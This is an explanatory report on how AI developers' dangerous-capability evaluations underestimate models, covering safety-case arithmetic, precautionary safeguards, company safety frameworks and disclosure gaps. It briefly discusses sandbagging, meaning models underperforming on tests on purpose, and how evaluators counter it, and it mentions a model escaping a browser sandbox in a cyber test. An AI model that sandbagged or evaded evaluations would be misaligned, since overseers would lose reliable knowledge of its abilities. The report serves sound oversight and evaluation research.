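Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats claims as either true or false, and suggest giving each a probability instead. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of the template, the argument that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within a week. All seven components of that argument must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

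That allows 0.7% of doubt per component. Even the careful test in the table leaves a 1.2% chance of danger, which would exceed this limit.

However, the 99.3% figure shouldn't become a standard. It comes from two formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend for general use. The formulas give lower confidence as an argument grows, almost regardless of its structure, so a thorough argument in many small steps scores lower than a careless one in a few big steps. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method allows confidence to rise when several different kinds of evidence support the same claim. For example, a developer could add a trial in which novices attempt the task with the model's help. The developer would still have to judge how independent the evidence is, so more challenges on the old scaffold would add little confidence.

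In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. To stay below that limit when testing leaves a 1.2% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, the yearly chance that a model with the ability would cause the event has to be below about one in 120,000. If testing leaves an 11% chance, it has to be below about one in 1.1 million. Nobody can currently estimate such numbers reliably, which is why Goemans and colleagues prefer a limit described in words. But the arithmetic suggests that a few failed tests aren't enough to support an argument of this kind. Most of the confidence has to come from the model being obviously far from dangerous before anyone tests it.

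### Three outcomes of an underestimate

An underestimate does not always affect the decision. Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 32 hours. Three developers use weak elicitation, and each accepts that better elicitation and progress before its next test could together multiply its model's score by up to 16.

| Developer | Measured horizon | Highest plausible horizon | Horizon the model can really reach | Outcome |
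|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 2 hours | The argument stands |
| B | 4 hours | 64 hours | 12 hours | The conclusion is true but unsupported |
| C | 4 hours | 64 hours | 40 hours | The verdict is wrong |

An underestimate undermines a safety case if the developer would decide differently were the model as capable as the highest plausible score indicates. Developer A would not, because 8 hours is still well below the threshold, so its argument is sound even though it has underestimated its model by a factor of four. Developers B and C would have to decide differently at 64 hours, so neither has shown that its model is safe.

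B and C have the same evidence when they decide. Only a better test could show that B's model is harmless and C's is not. B therefore can't defend its decision on the grounds that it turned out to be correct.

This test is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a sound safety case, which is that no credible new information would change the assessment. A higher score from another team would be very credible new information. If such a score would overturn the conclusion, and the developer has no good reason to rule it out, the case isn't sound yet.

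The word "plausible" lets a developer choose a convenient limit. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case avoids some of this problem by stating its allowances in advance. They cover a year of expected improvements from scaffolds and prompts, as well as some further training. Once the model exceeds them, the developer must write a new safety case. But these allowances are for future progress. If the testers have already underestimated the model's capability by a factor of four, an allowance added to the measured score may be used up on the day of release.

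**True but unsupported.** Meta's reassuring conclusion from its cyber tests belongs in the same category as Developer B's. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a developer hasn't justified its elicitation, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond its results on the specific tests. The developer can still report that the model failed those tasks in that set-up, which is useful for tracking progress. The danger is that B releases its model, sees no harm, and concludes that its testing works. C used the same method, and B may use it again on a more capable model.

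**Wrong verdict.** Developer C will set its protections too low because it has treated the capabilities its model has shown as all that security has to guard against. Barnett and Thiergart describe such capabilities as the minimum to guard against, and add that developers can't be sure how much further to go. C may leave out filters for dangerous requests, guard the weights less carefully, and release the model to too many people.

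A low score can lead a developer to settle for ordinary security. If somebody then steals the weights, elicitation that was adequate when attackers could only use a hosted service is no longer adequate. A developer that relies on its testers having better access than attackers therefore needs strong security even when scores are low.

A measurement that supports a monitored release of a model may not support publishing its weights, because the estimate of the highest plausible score would then have to account for several years of new techniques.

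### When a new model inherits an old verdict

Developers sometimes argue that a new model is safe because it is hardly more capable than an older one they have already judged safe. This saves a lot of work, and the comparison may still be fair if a missing file lowers both models' scores by about the same amount.

The argument has two weak points, and the first is the verdict on the older model. On RE-Bench, Anthropic measured only a tiny improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already scored more than twice as high with Sonnet 3.6. Anyone who had declared Sonnet 3.6 safe based on Anthropic's score, and Sonnet 3.7 safe because it was only slightly better, would have relied on an underestimate both times.

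The other weak point is the measured difference, since a test can miss more of a stronger model's ability. In an example from Bova and colleagues' mathematical model, tests detect danger well up to level 6 on a ten-point scale and poorly above it. Their formula gives an average estimate of 5.5 for an AI model whose true level is 6, and about 5.8 for one whose true level is 8. A real increase of two levels therefore looks like an increase of 0.3, and the comparison is most reassuring when the developer lacks good tests for the higher levels.

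Small errors also accumulate along a chain of comparisons. Suppose there is an 11% chance that the original model was already dangerous. The developer then compares each of its next five models only with the one before, and each has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed if its predecessors hadn't. The chance that the fifth new model is dangerous is about 20%, even though no comparison found a problem.

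OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied partly on such a comparison with o3, which the company had placed below its High level. If OpenAI turned out to have under-elicited o3, the verdict on gpt-oss would also lose some of its support. A developer should therefore record which earlier verdicts each safety case depends on and, if one of those verdicts fails, reopen every case that relied on it.

A comparison is most convincing when evaluators elicit both models as well as they can, using the methods that suit each, and when there is separate evidence that the older model is safe. Years of public use without serious harm are some evidence of this. But if the older model had safeguards throughout, that record is evidence about the model with safeguards, whereas an inability argument has to hold without them.

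### Assuming that the model is dangerous

A developer can avoid much of this by assuming that the model has the dangerous ability and protecting it accordingly. The safety case then has to show that the model can't cause the harm with the safeguards in place, rather than that it couldn't cause the harm even without them. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument. An underestimate at that threshold does no damage, because the developer would apply the same safeguards at the highest plausible score.

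Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. It explained that it could no longer clearly rule out the relevant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which it had ruled out for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

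OpenAI took the same precaution in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch.

GPT-6 Astra shows the benefit of restricting a model early. OpenAI announced early restrictions on internal work with the model on August 7, 2026. On September 1, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber and said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, the work could have continued without the stricter controls for another 25 days. More recently, Google initially limited access to Gemini 4 Argon because of its cyber abilities.

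Precautionary filters block some legitimate biologists and security researchers, and strong security slows a company's own staff. Precaution also doesn't work for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

Failed tests are also hard to interpret when a safety case relies on safeguards. A developer usually tests safeguards by asking a red team to break through them. If the red team fails, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have lacked the time or skill to find a weakness. The developer is now uncertain about how well the red team attacked the safeguards instead of how well the evaluation elicited the model's capabilities.

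### Safeguards for the wrong level

A developer that classifies a model as a precaution still needs good capability tests, because the inability argument now applies to the next threshold. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections, it also concluded, from evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, that the model didn't need the stronger ASL-4 ones. OpenAI's High classification of GPT-5.3-Codex similarly assumed that the model was below Critical. The next threshold can become relevant quickly. OpenAI's first model at the Critical level came less than seven months after its first precautionary High classification for cyber.

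If a developer underestimates how far a model has passed a threshold, its safeguards can work as designed and still be too weak. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help, and a filter stops 99% of them, so ten get through. If each of those ten has an independent 1% chance of leading to a successful attack, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If the model is more capable than the developer thought and that 1% is instead 20%, the chance of at least one success is about 89%, even though the filter still stops 99% of attempts.

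The right level of security also depends on the capability estimate. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard doesn't aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. That may be reasonable for a model that could help novices, but not for one that would give a government a major new weapon. A developer that has underestimated its model won't know which kind it has, and may protect it too weakly.

Developers should therefore design their safeguards for the highest capability the model could plausibly have, even after they have accepted that it is over the threshold. They also need to keep testing. A company that has classified a model as dangerous may see little reason to run another difficult evaluation, but without one it can't tell how much stronger its safeguards need to be.

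## What policies and laws require, and what developers report

A developer's own safety policy largely determines how hard it has to try when it tests a model. Some of these policies now have legal weight. California requires large developers to publish one, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit one to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

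### How hard OpenAI has to try

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement appears among the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, so the April 2025 version seems to have still been in force in late 2026.

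Under OpenAI's framework, a test should approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model. OpenAI commits to using the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. It adjusts the effort to the access people will have. For example, it would fine-tune a model during testing if it planned to release the weights.

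This is a demanding standard, and it rules out a test in which most of the failures are refusals. But OpenAI doesn't mention repeated attempts or token budgets in its rules on elicitation, though both have changed scores a great deal. It also ties fine-tuning to the access it expects people to have, which may not include the access of someone who steals the model. A tester could follow the wording, give a hosted model one attempt per task, and still measure much less than an attacker could achieve.

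OpenAI adds that it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that evaluations give a lower bound but objects that their whole point is to find an upper bound. The objection is right for an inability argument. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account but doesn't say how.

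Its planned response to sandbagging is stricter. Evaluators should either elicit the model in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on the model's score without sandbagging. A bad scaffold can hide just as much capability, so there is no obvious reason to require an upper bound only for sandbagging.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It repeats the point about lower bounds and adds that the company will use "appropriate safety margins". The only example is that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. That is a sensible precaution, but it gives outsiders no margin to check. One company could allow for a twofold elicitation gap and another for a tenfold one, and both could call their margins appropriate.

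Other companies handle the margin differently. Anthropic once used a 6x buffer but dropped it. Google's alert threshold allows for growth in capability, but it protects against weak elicitation only if Google has set it low enough to cover both.

### When a lighter test is enough

OpenAI's policy allows something close to Stein-Perlman's indicator tests. Every model that the *Preparedness Framework* covers goes through automated "scalable evaluations" before release. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a danger level. The policy also describes slower, more expensive "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, attacks by human experts, and tests by outside organisations.

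If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't dangerous and recommend nothing further. A test that takes little effort to run can therefore be the only basis for the decision. That is acceptable if OpenAI has set the thresholds low enough and checked them recently against a full evaluation. OpenAI says that it validates these tests with periodic deep dives, but it doesn't say how often, or how far below the danger level an indicative threshold has to be.

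OpenAI also wants its tests to have both high precision and high recall. High precision means that few alarms are false, and high recall means that the test misses few dangerous models. A developer often has to choose between them. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and compare two alarm levels for the same test:

| Alarm level | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
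| 50% | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 33% | 100% |

The lower level is the right one for ruling danger out, even though it looks worse if both measures count equally. The deep dives can identify the 20 false alarms, but not the two dangerous models that the higher level misses.

In its newer document, OpenAI comes closer to the logic of an easier test. It says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't show that it has. This is true of a strictly easier task, and it is a useful principle to have in a company's policy. But readers can't apply it without knowing which tests OpenAI means, because failing a test doesn't help rule out the threshold if a dangerous model could fail it too.

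If OpenAI has placed a model below its High level, a version that it has distilled (trained to imitate the larger model), fine-tuned or compressed ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think that version is significantly more capable. For that exception to work, somebody has to notice the increase. Running the automated tests on every such version would be a quick way to check, and a good use of an easier test, provided the verdict on the original model was sound.

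A change in access can also require new testing, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI gives enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features as examples. It sets no date for repeat tests but promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" when elicitation techniques improve. Anthropic's current policy sets deadlines for publishing but not for testing.

Under its newer framework, OpenAI also has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. Listing these conditions could serve much of the same purpose as a testing schedule. For example, OpenAI could write that the justification no longer holds if anyone publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's score on a given hacking test. Outsiders could then watch for that event, but only if OpenAI publishes the condition, which it doesn't promise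 to do.

### Who checks

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". The advisory group may also ask for independent expert opinions. OpenAI can therefore follow its policy without anyone outside the company having checked the elicitation.

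Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero on the criterion for involving an internal audit. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The totals are low partly because the companies are graded against the standards of nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its practices. A fairer comparison may be with what the companies already do. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%. The grades also measure what companies promise in writing, so a company may test better or worse than its score suggests. They date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

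The most important criterion for an inability argument is how much risk a company will accept, because that determines how wide the margin must be. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments when they revised their policies. Unless a company logs its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standard.

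### What the law adds

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, because it is much easier to show that a company made only 40 attempts per task after committing to 50 than to show that it failed to use "appropriate elicitation".

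OpenAI's more specific promises about testing seem to be the harder ones to enforce. The company has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Californian law. That document's account of risk assessment refers to "state-of-the-art" evaluations, but it doesn't repeat the commitments to test a model version that almost never refuses and to use the best available scaffolds. Those commitments are in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and as sometimes going beyond the law.

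The two documents also define harm differently. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer that counts smaller disasters as unacceptable would normally lower its capability threshold, and a model comfortably below the old threshold might not be below the new one. Yet the newer document's danger levels for biological weapons have almost the same wording as the old ones. The same levels could serve both definitions if they were very cautious to begin with, but OpenAI doesn't argue that they were.

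European regulators may be able to check more than the public can, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is only the public summary of the safety framework that the company maintains under the EU code. The code's second draft also addressed the problem of refusals by asking developers to compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They warned that later drafts might not keep this request.

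### What companies reported in 2025

A company's reports are the main evidence of how it carried out its policy. In 2025, Stein-Perlman reviewed the biological and cyber claims in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies usually gave results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe, or what result would have changed their minds.

In its report on o3, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation. On the other three, by Stein-Perlman's reading, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. By METR's later count, it fell short of the experts on one of the four. If OpenAI's verdict depended on that test, OpenAI needed to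 tell its readers.

Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making such weapons. Google mentioned open-ended testing by experts, but the only results it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. A reader couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger than one.

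Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests. In Stein-Perlman's view, it mostly failed to explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on, and he called at least two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. This is weak evidence of safety, because Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, and a weaker model could have crossed it too.

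The cyber reports had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of three simulated networks. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on the three networks, but gave no score.

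None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked his examples of weak elicitation because the companies had published too little for a systematic study. His complaint about missing explanations doesn't depend on his choice of examples in the same way, since anyone can check whether a given report includes an explanation.

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI had found a more basic problem in reports from 2024, which often didn't make clear whether a company had tested a model with its safeguards on or off. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta said in one sentence that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1, without saying which version it had tested. In another Meta report, models supposedly running without guardrails kept refusing requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version but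 didn't give its refusal rate. OpenAI did best, reporting results for o1 both before and after it added safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues want results both with and without safeguards because the two have different uses. Developers need the score without safeguards to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The score with safeguards shows whether the safeguards work, which matters even for a harmless hosted model, because the developer will probably rely on the same safeguards when its next model is dangerous. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the version with safeguards, so they couldn't check the score without them, which is the more important of the two.

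### What has improved since

OpenAI's September 2026 reporting on GPT-6 Astra is better in some respects. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments from the preceding days. It ran more tests before concluding in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

The evidence also resembles what the Critical threshold describes. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another assessment, it combined flaws in a hardened operating system. It is easier to see why these results would support the verdict than it was with o3's biology scores. How many such systems a model must break into to count as Critical is still a matter of judgment.

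Astra's system card also has a dated list of changes. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model can therefore check that both were given the same test.

But Astra is a poor test of whether companies have become better at explaining failures, because its main cyber result was a success, so OpenAI didn't have to defend its elicitation. Google didn't have to defend its elicitation either, because it said in its report on Gemini 4 Argon that it can't rule out that the model has reached various thresholds. Both companies are more candid than in 2025, partly because they no longer claim that these models are too weak to be dangerous in the areas concerned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts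 of the company's approach in November 2026, and does not mention inability.

METR, an outside evaluator, gave the best recent example of how to report an ambiguous score when it reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers reported their own tests this way, readers could see how much the conclusions depended on the developers' choices.

Reports also still leave out versions of a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover the Pro version. In October 2026 the company published its card for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for Astra. An addendum avoids repetition and is adequate if it states which tests OpenAI reran and which results it carried over.

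### Why companies hold back details

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, and the reasoning behind a decision to release a major model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise this where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify some secrecy. A list of the laboratory steps on which a model gives good advice could help someone make a weapon, and a company may have spent a lot of money on its scaffold.

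Companies leave out much more than these reasons justify. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of attempts per task, the token budget, the share of runs that ended in a refusal, or the fact that a score of 60% would have changed the company's mind. OpenAI already had internal thresholds for biology when it tested its open models, and chose not to share them. Publishing a threshold is also awkward for a company because the next model may cross it just before a planned release.

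For material that really is sensitive, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least publish whether the model crossed each threshold and give the full methods and results to a government testing body. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the body can say publicly whether it agrees.

### Weak elicitation in the research literature

Lawmakers also learn about AI from academic papers, which have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Frontier Lag* searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning.

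The audit used Epoch AI's combined capability scale to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available to the public when the researchers ran their tests. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

Readers mostly could not tell how the models had been elicited. Among papers on reasoning models whose full text the auditors could obtain, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 18.4% of all the full texts gave the date of the tests. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. A hospital regulator could read that AI fails at diagnosis when the finding was that a small, cheap model failed without reasoning, tools or web search.

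The audit also illustrates how modest losses compound. If nine features of a test set-up each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.95^9, or about 63%, of its performance. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. These figures are only a rough guide because the losses in real tests aren't independent. For example, extra computation can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

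The size of the lag is uncertain. Most papers gave no test date, so the auditors estimated one. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score on the scale, the median lag was only 3.52 points. Those researchers may have been more careful, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the lag in the other papers. A language model sorted the papers, and the auditors checked its work mainly against other language models. They estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers.

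*Frontier Lag* did not rerun any of the studies, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model. It also didn't trace which papers policymakers had read, and its five subjects don't include weapons or cyberattacks. It is good evidence that papers rarely report elicitation, but only indirect evidence that policy has suffered. Still, a lawmaker who turns to the literature to check a company's claim that its model is weak will often find another weakly elicited result that seems to confirm it.

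### What a report needs to disclose

The auditors propose a 13-item checklist for academic papers, which includes the exact model version, the test date, and the settings for reasoning, tools and prompts. A safety report needs more than that, because its readers have to judge whether a failure rules out danger. To judge a developer's shortcuts, an outsider needs the following:

1. **The model.** The exact version tested, the date, and any difference from the version that people will use, including stronger modes and later fine-tuning.
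2. **The danger.** The threat model, the capability threshold, and the skill, budget and access that the developer assumes an attacker has.
3. **The role of each test.** Whether it is the full evaluation, a strictly easier task or an indicator. For an easier task, the report should explain why a dangerous model would have to pass it. For an indicator, it should give the earlier models' scores on both tests.
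4. **The elicitation.** The scaffold, tools, fine-tuning, reasoning setting, token budget and number of attempts, with scores at several budgets so that readers can see whether the curve has levelled off.
5. **The failures.** How many runs ended in refusals, broken tools or exhausted budgets, what share of transcripts somebody read, and how the score changes with the treatment of cheating.
6. **The deciding score.** The result that would have changed the verdict, fixed before the test, with the reason for choosing it.
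7. **The margin.** How much the developer allows for better elicitation and for progress, and the date or event that will trigger the next test.
8. **Inherited verdicts.** Any earlier model whose safety the argument depends on, and which results the developer carried over without rerunning the test.
9. **The checkers.** Who outside the company examined the work, how long they had, whether they could use a version without safeguards, and whether the company could edit their findings.
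10. **The omissions.** What the developer has withheld, why, and which outside body has seen it.

A careful evaluation produces most of this information anyway. A developer can report the deciding score in one sentence, such as "The model solved 4 of 40 challenges, and we would have treated 10 as a sign that it might be dangerous." The scores at several budgets and the outside check are the expensive items. A developer whose model is far below the threshold can reasonably do less of both if it reports how far below the model scored.
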